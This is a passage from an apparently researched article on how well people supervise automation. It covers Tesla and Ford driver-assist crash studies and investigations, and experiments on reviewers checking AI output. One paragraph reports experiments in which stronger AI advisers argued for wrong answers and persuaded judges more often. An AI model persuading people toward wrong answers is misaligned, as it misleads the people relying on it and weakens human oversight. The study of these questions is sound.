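The warnings are a poor measure of inattention, though. In about half of the silent warnings for which the video was clear enough, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers also looked at the road or mirrors for 77 per cent of the ten seconds before a silent warning. During the warning that share fell to 56 per cent, mainly because they looked at the screen that displayed it.

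Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods around warnings, so they could not tell whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips. Many short lapses may be safer than a few long ones, since a long look away gives a hazard more time to develop unseen. The threat of a lockout may have helped to shorten the long lapses. Nine of the 16 lockouts happened in the first week and only one in the last, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline is weak evidence about the other drivers.

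### Tesla drivers who saw trouble coming

The main evidence that Level 2 drivers remain attentive comes from an earlier MIT study of Tesla drivers, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019). The MIT team examined 18,928 disengagements, when Autopilot stopped controlling the car. (IIHS researchers use "disengagement" to mean that a driver has stopped paying attention.) The MIT team looked for "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

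They found about 8,700 such situations. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 per cent of them and responded quickly in another 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent fell under "other", and none involved a slow response or a missed problem. Fridman and colleagues concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance".

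The 8,700 situations were all moments when Autopilot stopped, usually because the driver took over. If Autopilot drifts over a lane marking and corrects itself while the driver is reading a message, it stays on, so the study has no record of the failure. The method finds failures that drivers caught but leaves out most of those they missed without consequences. Finding no misses therefore doesn't show that drivers miss fewer than about one failure in 2,900, as it would if the sample were fair. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* also argues that the study falls well short of dispelling concerns about Autopilot's safety.

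The finding is still evidence against the idea that Level 2 drivers stop watching, because people who had stopped could not have anticipated thousands of problems. But the drivers in the study were early users who had chosen a Tesla, and they may have known its weaknesses better than later buyers.

They also had frequent reminders of those weaknesses. They drove about 323,000 miles, 34.8 per cent of them on Autopilot, and encountered a tricky situation roughly every 13 Autopilot miles. Not all of these were failures, because drivers often took over before Autopilot could fail. But a driver who expects trouble several times a week has good reason to stay alert. According to Koopman and Osyk, people supervise well when trouble is this frequent. The study cannot show whether the same drivers would stay vigilant if trouble came every 1,300 miles.

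A later MIT study suggests the opposite. ScienceAlert reports that 22 per cent of drivers' off-road glances lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 per cent with it off. InsideEVs reports that the researchers based their model on glances surrounding 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off, so this sample also leaves out failures that drivers never noticed.

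The two MIT results are compatible. A commuter who knows where Autopilot struggles can look up before those places and take long glances away in between. That strategy works for familiar problems but not for a failure the driver has never encountered. Drivers can also watch the road without understanding what the car is about to do. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

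### Do drivers pay less attention to a better system?

None of these studies follows the same drivers from a less capable system to a more capable one, which would most directly test whether attention falls as reliability rises. A decline in attention over four weeks with unchanged software fits the trust loop, but it is evidence about the effect of experience, since the car did not become more reliable.

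The closest comparison is between Reagan's groups A and B, whom the researchers recruited by the same criteria and trained similarly. Group B, with the improved steering, did slightly more side tasks with Pilot Assist in both fortnights, but took their hands off the wheel less. The groups contained different people and logged only a few hours on the system, so chance could easily explain both differences.

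Group C behaved very differently from the others, but its recruitment and training had changed as well as its software. For this group, the researchers looked for people who drove at least 100 motorway miles a week, and the training emphasised the system's benefits instead of its limits. Reagan told IIHS that the team could not say for sure that the software explained the differences in behaviour.

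The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that group C relaxed so quickly because they drove so much on roads where Pilot Assist works well. If so, reliability would have had an effect even without a software change, since a system fails less often when drivers use it mainly on easy roads. McDonnell's finding that supervising became easier only on the simpler motorway fits this explanation. Neither study measured how often the system failed on each kind of road.

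Surveys compare more systems but rely on drivers' own reports. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver steers were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in unnerving situations. Drivers' habits may therefore differ between systems, but this finding concerns a design choice, not how often each system fails.

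Better software could reduce uncaught failures even if it made drivers less attentive. Suppose drivers miss every failure that happens during a side task and catch all the others, and that software explains the whole difference between groups A and C. In the second fortnight, drivers would then miss 18.8 per cent of failures with the old software and 33.7 per cent with the new. The new software would be safer if it failed less than 56 per cent as often as the old. On the figures for the first fortnight, when group A was still cautious, it would have to fail less than 18 per cent as often. Reagan and colleagues did not measure how often either version failed, so their data cannot establish whether the updates met either threshold.

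Software updates to cars already in use make a better study possible. Mueller's Teslas ran 12 versions of the software during the trial, but the researchers did not examine how the updates affected drivers. A study could film the same drivers before and after an update and compare them with drivers who had not yet received it. This would help separate the effect of the software from the effect of growing experience. The study would also have to count the system's failures, including those that drivers did not notice.

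## What Level 2 crash records can and cannot show

Field studies record ordinary driving, which almost never ends in a crash. U.S. federal investigators start with crashes, so they see failures that neither the car nor the driver caught. The NTSB investigates a few crashes in depth. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, looks for defects across whole fleets and can press manufacturers to recall cars.

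Three of the NTSB's early investigations concerned fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot:

- In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a car drove into a truck that was crossing its path. According to NHTSA, neither the driver nor the automatic brakes reacted. The driver's last recorded action, less than two minutes earlier, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as causes.
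- In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered an SUV into the area between a motorway and its exit, where it hit a barrier. The NTSB found that the driver did not respond, probably because of a game on his phone, and that the car monitored him ineffectively.
- In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a car went under a truck that was crossing the road. The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's reliance on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

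None of the three drivers did anything to avoid the crash. But when a driver brakes in time, there is no crash for the NTSB to investigate, so its cases cannot show how often drivers step in successfully.

### Hazards in plain view

NHTSA opened its main Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by lights, flares or cones. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did not act.

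Before closing its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, NHTSA analysed 956 crashes in which the system was allegedly on. It set aside 489, for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, Autopilot being off or too little data, according to its closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

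The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

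More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds, well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

This is good evidence that Autopilot drivers missed failures they could have caught. It is weaker evidence that Autopilot made them inattentive, because drivers of ordinary cars also run into things in plain view while looking at a phone. NHTSA's analysis includes no comparable figures for manual driving.

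Because the 82 per cent is a share of crashes, it also leaves out most drivers who braked in time, so it is not a miss rate. The MIT study of Tesla drivers left out most of the misses instead. Combining the two would not give a miss rate either, because they cover different drivers, years and roads.

The 111 accidental overrides do not fit the formula for uncaught failures, because they did not involve a failure by the automation to detect something. The driver unknowingly turned off the automated steering by nudging the wheel too hard, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash followed in less than five seconds.

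NHTSA blamed a mismatch between how much Autopilot did and how little it required of the driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought discouraged drivers from taking part. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA's criticism concerns how much Autopilot did and how its controls were designed, so it does not depend on how rarely Autopilot failed.

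In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of its US fleet, and sent them a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent and let the car suspend Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall (Digital Trends, 2026). In April 2024, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes of cars that already had it.

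### Two Fords and three stationary cars

The most detailed recent account of Level 2 crashes is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It covers two night-time crashes, eight days apart in early 2024, that killed three people in total. In both, the driver of a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain motorways. Each car hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked.

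In San Antonio, the driver was looking back and forth between the road and the navigation screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for a total of one second, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The car's camera system warned him twice in those 30 seconds, but it classed him as attentive in the final five because a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset its timer.

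The driver in the Philadelphia crash was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera system registered her as looking at the road, and investigators got the same result when they seated another person in the same position. She was also impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because false alarms would make the car brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could in principle respond, but Ford told investigators it would not expect that system to do so in conditions like these.

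The failure was therefore rare per mile but almost certain whenever a stationary car appeared ahead at that speed. A driver could cover thousands of miles without encountering this situation or learning how the car would respond to it. If drivers learn about a car one capability at a time, as Koopman expects, they have no chance to learn about this failure before they need to intervene.

Ford stressed that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. But a car that works as designed can still need its driver to intervene. Reuters reported that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

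In both cases, the driver ahead swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, so a person watching the road could see it. But the car ahead may have hidden the stationary vehicle from the Ford driver until the swerve, leaving less time to react.

The NTSB attributes both drivers' distraction to overreliance on the automation. The evidence that they were distracted is strong, but the evidence that overreliance was the cause is weaker. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, and an impaired driver with a phone might have crashed in any car. Nobody can tell from two crashes how these drivers would have behaved without BlueCruise.

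### Full Self-Driving in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into FSD to an engineering analysis, its more thorough stage of investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why. FSD relies on cameras alone and is supposed to warn the driver when glare or dust impairs them. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car gave no warning until immediately before impact. It had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

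The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars but is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more under review. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is not a crash rate, because it leaves out the miles driven. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in how Tesla labelled its data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

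A separate investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars. It began with more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. It examines the car's errors more directly and can include violations that harm nobody, but only if drivers or witnesses notice them.

CNA reported in September 2026 that NBC News had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. If the videos are genuine, some drivers at times miss nearly every failure, because a sleeping driver notices only those that wake them. The videos cannot show how common this is, or whether it is becoming more common. More people may be using FSD, or filming those who do. The videos do suggest that the system can run for some time without help, since few people could sleep in a car that needed correcting every few minutes.

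On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene. The driver, aged 22, reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, though the car's logs may show whether it was. The driver has an obvious reason to blame the software. If his account is true, the crash closely resembles those that led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot in 2021, but it involved a different and more capable system.

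### Who reports a crash

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A crash qualifies if, for example, it killed someone, deployed an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow.

The rule needs this window because the system may switch off just before impact. In the crashes NHTSA had studied by 2022, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average. But the window also includes crashes in which the driver had already taken over. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes one in Texas. Whether such a crash belongs in the count depends on why the driver took over. The driver may have noticed the car's mistake too late to correct it, or may have created the danger by pressing the wrong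 pedal.

The number of reports also varies widely between companies. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford had submitted 35 and nine other manufacturers fewer than ten each. Yet more than half of the 2023 cars from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla could steer and control their speed at the same time.

Tesla's total is higher partly because its cars report many crashes to the company automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. Automatic reports do not explain the whole gap, because 17 per cent of Tesla's reports, about 415 crashes, came from other sources, and that is 12 times Ford's total. Tesla drivers may use Level 2 for far more miles, or they may crash more often per mile. The database cannot show which, because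 it does not record how far anyone drove.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. NHTSA's Autopilot review covered 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, and 510 from the following year. Crashes per month rose about fivefold. Frontal crashes per month only doubled, and they fell from 32 to 13 per cent of the total. Meanwhile the fleet grew, the reporting order took effect partway through the first period, and NHTSA used a different method for the second, so it is hard to tell whether the overall rise reflects worse supervision or the smaller share of frontal crashes reflects better supervision.

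In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with automated vehicle control systems on. In 2026, it closed that recommendation as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". The NTSB now wants cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes automatically and to record what the Level 2 system was doing. Both changes would improve the crash count, but the NTSB did not ask for mileage in any of its six new recommendations.

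The public also sees only part of what companies submit. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) note redactions in the federal records of the cases they describe.

### Does Level 2 prevent crashes at all?

A system that made supervision worse could still be worth having if it prevented more crashes than it caused. The NTSB cites a 2024 study of this question by IIHS, which car insurers fund. IIHS compared Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, it found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate, and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

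The study avoids much of the reporting problem because it compares all crashes in each group of cars, whether or not the system was on. But this makes any effect of the system hard to detect. Suppose owners use Level 2 for a tenth of their driving and it halves their risk of crashing on those miles. If those miles were otherwise as risky as the rest, the car's overall crash rate would fall by only 5 per cent. An equally large increase in risk could also go unnoticed.

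The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems. It also cannot show whether danger peaks at intermediate reliability, since the study did not measure how often each system failed.

Tesla publishes its own crash rates with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device. NHTSA objects that Tesla does not know of every crash. A car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send its data, and Tesla receives data largely for crashes in which such a device deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes.

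The objection rules out comparing Tesla's figure with a national rate for all police-reported crashes. That comparison would make even an average car look about five and a half times as safe as it is. The objection matters less when comparing Teslas on Autopilot with other Teslas, because the same kinds of crashes are missing from both groups. This second comparison would be distorted only if airbags went off in a different share of Autopilot crashes than of other Tesla crashes, or if the data failed to arrive more often for one group.

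Differences between roads are a bigger problem for the comparison within Tesla's fleet. Suppose every car crashes once per 3 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95 per cent of Autopilot miles and 30 per cent of other miles are on motorways, Autopilot will average 2.7 million miles per crash and manual driving 1.25 million. Autopilot would appear more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. Tesla would have to compare crash rates on the same kinds of road, and ideally for the same drivers, to show a real benefit.

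### The figures that would trace the curve

To find out whether danger peaks at intermediate reliability, researchers need the numbers of failures, interventions and crashes per mile for several versions of the same software. Suppose an older version fails dangerously 100 times per million miles and drivers catch 99 of those failures, while a newer version fails 10 times and drivers catch eight. If every missed failure causes a crash, someone who counted only interventions would see a roughly twelvefold improvement, while someone who counted only crashes would see them double and might conclude that the software had become worse. Researchers need both counts to see that the failure rate fell to a tenth while the share of failures that drivers missed rose from 1 to 20 per cent.

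Researchers would also have to decide which interventions prevented a crash, because drivers often take over when the car would not have crashed. Manufacturers could replay each takeover in a simulator without the driver's input, much as Uber tested its new software on a simulation of the Tempe crash. They would also have to review footage for harmless failures that nobody noticed.

The versions would also have to run on similar roads. Drivers who trust a new version may start using it in city traffic, where any version fails more often.

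Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB gives such figures in its reports on these investigations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for some of the data needed to calculate them. This includes the miles driven each month since July 2024 with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand, and the FSD version in each crash in poor visibility. The letter also asks for any comparisons Tesla has made between versions, so the company may already have some of the relevant information. But the request divides the mileage by month and car model, not by software version. If several versions were in use in the same month, NHTSA could not calculate a crash rate for each one from those figures alone.

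## Reviewers who check the output of accurate AI systems

Researchers can measure a reviewer's miss rate much more easily than a driver's. The reviewer sees the AI system's answers one at a time, researchers can know in advance which answers are wrong, and every decision leaves a record, including mistakes that harm nobody.

Reviewing AI output also fails in different ways from supervising an automated car. A programmer can usually stop and test AI-written code, so reaction time hardly matters, unlike in a motorway takeover. But a driver can see that a car isn't slowing for a stop sign, while a wrong diagnosis or an invented legal reference may look exactly like a correct one. The reviewer may never discover the mistake, and would then have no reason to trust the system less.

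Besides missing an AI's mistakes (over-acceptance), reviewers can introduce errors by changing correct answers (over-correction). The formula for uncaught failures includes only over-acceptance, so researchers studying reviewers need to count both kinds of error.

An experiment must vary the AI's accuracy to test directly whether people supervise a better system less well. Many experiments instead vary how the source of the advice is labelled. For example, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish doctors a diagnostic signal of fixed accuracy, labelled as either an AI prediction or the result of a common urine test. This design can show whether doctors treat AI differently from a familiar tool, but not how they would treat a more accurate AI. Other experiments give everyone the same AI, so they can show that people miss its errors, but not whether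 people would be more likely to miss an error if the AI were more accurate.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The best-known experiment that varied the AI's accuracy is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from the results of an international test of adult skills, so he could compare each decision with the candidate's real score.

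Recruiters worked with no AI, an AI that judged 75 per cent of candidates correctly, one that judged 85 per cent correctly, or a benchmark that was almost always right. They knew how accurate their AI was, and accurate decisions earned them a larger bonus. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, eight of them with the AI. The results below come from the other 32 applications. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

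| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Their decisions were one percentage point less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On the ten-point scale, which also gives credit for being confident when right, the difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). The worse AI may therefore have improved recruiters' sense of when they were right more than it improved their decisions.

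The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, though they did not open significantly more sections. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. This suggests that the less accurate AI slowed recruiters down, rather than that the more accurate one made them less attentive, as the paper's title implies.

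Retellings have made the result sound stronger. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, published by the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* claims that recruiters with the good AI also did worse than those without AI, but they actually did slightly better.

### Were the recruiters responding to accuracy?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) points out that the two groups also read different descriptions of their AI. Dell'Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the wording mattered rather than the percentages, because people rarely respond differently to numbers such as 75 and 85. He expects the difference in time and effort to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy.

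The practice session supports his suspicion. Over eight applications, the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the worse one 2, so recruiters could hardly have told them apart by experience. They must have relied mainly on what Dell'Acqua told them. This makes the experiment a weaker test of how people respond to seeing a machine fail less often. It matters less for an employer who wants to know what happens when staff get a better AI, since suppliers also describe better products more favorably.

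Collins also objects that recruiters would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted everything the better AI recommended. Their own changes lowered this to 74 per cent. He therefore thinks employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks instead of trying to keep them attentive.

### What the recruiters let through

Dell'Acqua does not report how many of the AI's errors the recruiters missed, but his other figures imply the number. Recruiters agreed with the AI that was 75 per cent accurate on 53 per cent of candidates, with the one that was 85 per cent accurate on 74 per cent, and with the near-perfect one on 85 per cent. A recruiter makes a correct decision either by following good advice or by rejecting bad advice, so the rates of agreement and accuracy together determine how many correct decisions were made each way.

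| Per 100 candidates | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI made | 25 | 15 |
| Errors the recruiter accepted | 1 | 7 |
| Right answers the recruiter overturned | 23 | 18 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 25 | 26 |

On these figures, recruiters missed about 5 per cent of the worse AI's errors and 48 per cent of the better AI's, so uncaught errors rose about fivefold as the AI improved. This would be a real example of the range in which uncaught errors rise with AI accuracy, before they peak and fall. Total accuracy hardly changed because recruiters with the better AI also overturned fewer correct answers.

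However, the implied miss rate of 5 per cent for the worse AI is hard to believe. It would mean that recruiters who were right about 72 per cent of candidates on their own caught 95 per cent of the AI's errors, while also overturning nearly a third of its right answers. The AI may have been less accurate on these 32 applications than it was overall. If it was right only 70 per cent of the time, for example, the implied miss rate would be 13 per cent. Or Dell'Acqua may have measured agreement in some other way. The raw data would show which explanation is right. Until someone checks, the calculation is more a reason to repeat the experiment than evidence of a peak.

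Even a successful replication would provide little evidence about very reliable systems, because both AIs made mistakes so often that a recruiter would encounter several in an hour of work.

### Better models, same final work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the Yale economist Ali Merali (2025) tested a wider range of AI models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions with one of 13 language models or without AI. Experts graded the results out of seven. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5.

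Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest more than 6. People who used the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, which was better than the weakest models alone but worse than the strongest. Merali concludes that people edited strong work down towards their own level.

Their mistake also cost them money, because work graded five or higher earned double pay, and many people with the strongest models would have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

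But these people were using a chatbot to do a task, not reviewing a finished answer. Merali collected the models' solo answers separately, so the comparison does not show what each person saw. Someone who asked a strong model a vague question, or asked for help with only part of the task, may have received a mediocre draft and left it unchanged. To study reviewing, an experimenter would have to give everyone the finished answer and record each change they made.

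The result also does not hold for every kind of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reported an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, in which the quality of the finished translations rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model. Perhaps translators can recognise a good sentence more easily than consultants can recognise a good report, but the trials differed in too many ways to test this.

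### The same mistake from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared how teachers responded to the same scoring mistake when they were told it came from a colleague or from an AI system. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. For some teachers four answers were correct, so a fair score was 8, and for others only one was correct, so a fair score was 2. The teachers then gave their own score.

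When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' scores were on average 1.4 points from the fair score if it came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased this distance by 22 per cent, based on a regression estimate of 0.3 points. The plain averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14 per cent. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

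A general tendency to believe machines would have affected both kinds of mistake, harsh scores and generous ones. The teachers also rated the AI lower than the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, so they did not simply trust it more. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who thought the AI competent were more likely to leave its harsh score unchanged. Perhaps people expect a machine to be strict, and so find a harsh score from it more plausible than a generous one.

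The suggestion itself affected teachers' scores more than its labeled source did. With either label, their scores were about half as far from the fair score as the harsh suggestion was, although they could have found the fair score exactly by counting the correct answers. Each teacher saw only one suggestion, so the experiment did not test how teachers respond after many good ones.

### When checking makes people more confident

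Most reviewers know that their AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reproduced this situation with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from the language model GPT-4, with an explanation. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75 per cent were correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final view.

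Their research did not help them beat the AI. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, and the two groups got 73 and 74 per cent right. After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

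Bias may not be the whole explanation. A wrong answer to a hard question often contains several true statements, and an unbiased person who confirms them will also become more confident. People's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they learned something from the research. Isolating the bias requires a comparison with people who research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer first. Ten people did this and got 73 per cent right, but their individual results ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, and ten people are too few to show a small difference.

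An earlier experiment by the same team points to a partial remedy. In that experiment, 192 people questioned a weaker model about four problems, three of which it had answered correctly. Those who had first read arguments for both possible answers did better on the problem the model got wrong, but were no more accurate overall. Across both groups, people were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone.

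Neither experiment shows that people check a more accurate AI less well, because the AI's accuracy was the same for everyone in each experiment. A more capable model may still be harder to check, because it writes more convincing explanations. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so were less accurate with them. Rarer errors could not have caused this, because stronger and weaker advisers argued for the wrong answer equally often.

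Expertise does not reliably protect people either. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues asked practising doctors to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly divided into those more and less sensitive to a treatment. The doctors could see from the patients' recoveries that the division was meaningless, but it still influenced how effective they thought the treatment was. According to DHInsights, they made the same mistake in a second experiment in which the treatment did nothing, and did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. Because the AI's classification was always wrong, the experiments tested whether doctors notice a useless system and do not show how they supervise a good one.

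### How people accept too much and correct too much

The same reviewers can both miss an AI's errors and spoil its right answers, although the two problems may seem to call for opposite advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were partly based on the same features of the image.

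A made-up radiologist shows how those two habits produce both kinds of error. She treats the AI as a separate source of evidence but gives it only a third of the weight it deserves. (In the calculation, she multiplies her own odds by the cube root of the AI's odds, with tumours and healthy scans equally common to begin with.)

| | Her own estimate of a tumour | AI's estimate | What she concludes | What she should conclude |
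|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on the same shadow | 80% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| They rely on different evidence | 30% | 90% | 47% | 79% |

When the AI agrees with a reviewer, she becomes more confident than she should, because it has only repeated what she already knew. If both judge a shadow on a scan to be harmless, for example, she is less likely to look again, so she accepts errors she would have made herself. When the AI disagrees and has evidence she lacks, she overrules it, rejecting its advice where it could have helped her most.

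Over-correction matters more as the AI improves, because there are more right answers to spoil. A reviewer who always catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its right answers will catch fewer errors and spoil more right answers as the AI's accuracy rises.

| AI accuracy | AI's errors per 100 answers | Caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
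| 75% | 25 | 15 | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.6 | 4.95 | 5.35 |

This reviewer is no less attentive at 99 per cent than at 75, but has gone from removing almost half of the errors to multiplying them by five. In general, reviewing helps only if

c/o > A/(1 − A)

where A is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and o is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. With a 75 per cent AI, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. With a 99 per cent AI, it must be more than 99 times.

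According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

A reviewer who cannot reliably tell the AI's errors from its right answers should overturn fewer answers as the AI improves, even though the reviewer will then miss a larger share of the errors. An ideal inspector would also require stronger evidence before overturning an answer as errors became rarer, but would still examine the evidence.

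These results apply less when the reviewer can test the AI's output. A recruiter has to guess from a CV whether someone is good at maths, so overriding the AI only replaces one guess with another. But a programmer who rejects code because it crashed when run is very unlikely to be overturning a right answer.

### Code review when AI does the writing

At most software companies, a programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later, when it attributed about 90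 per cent of pull requests to AI.

Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

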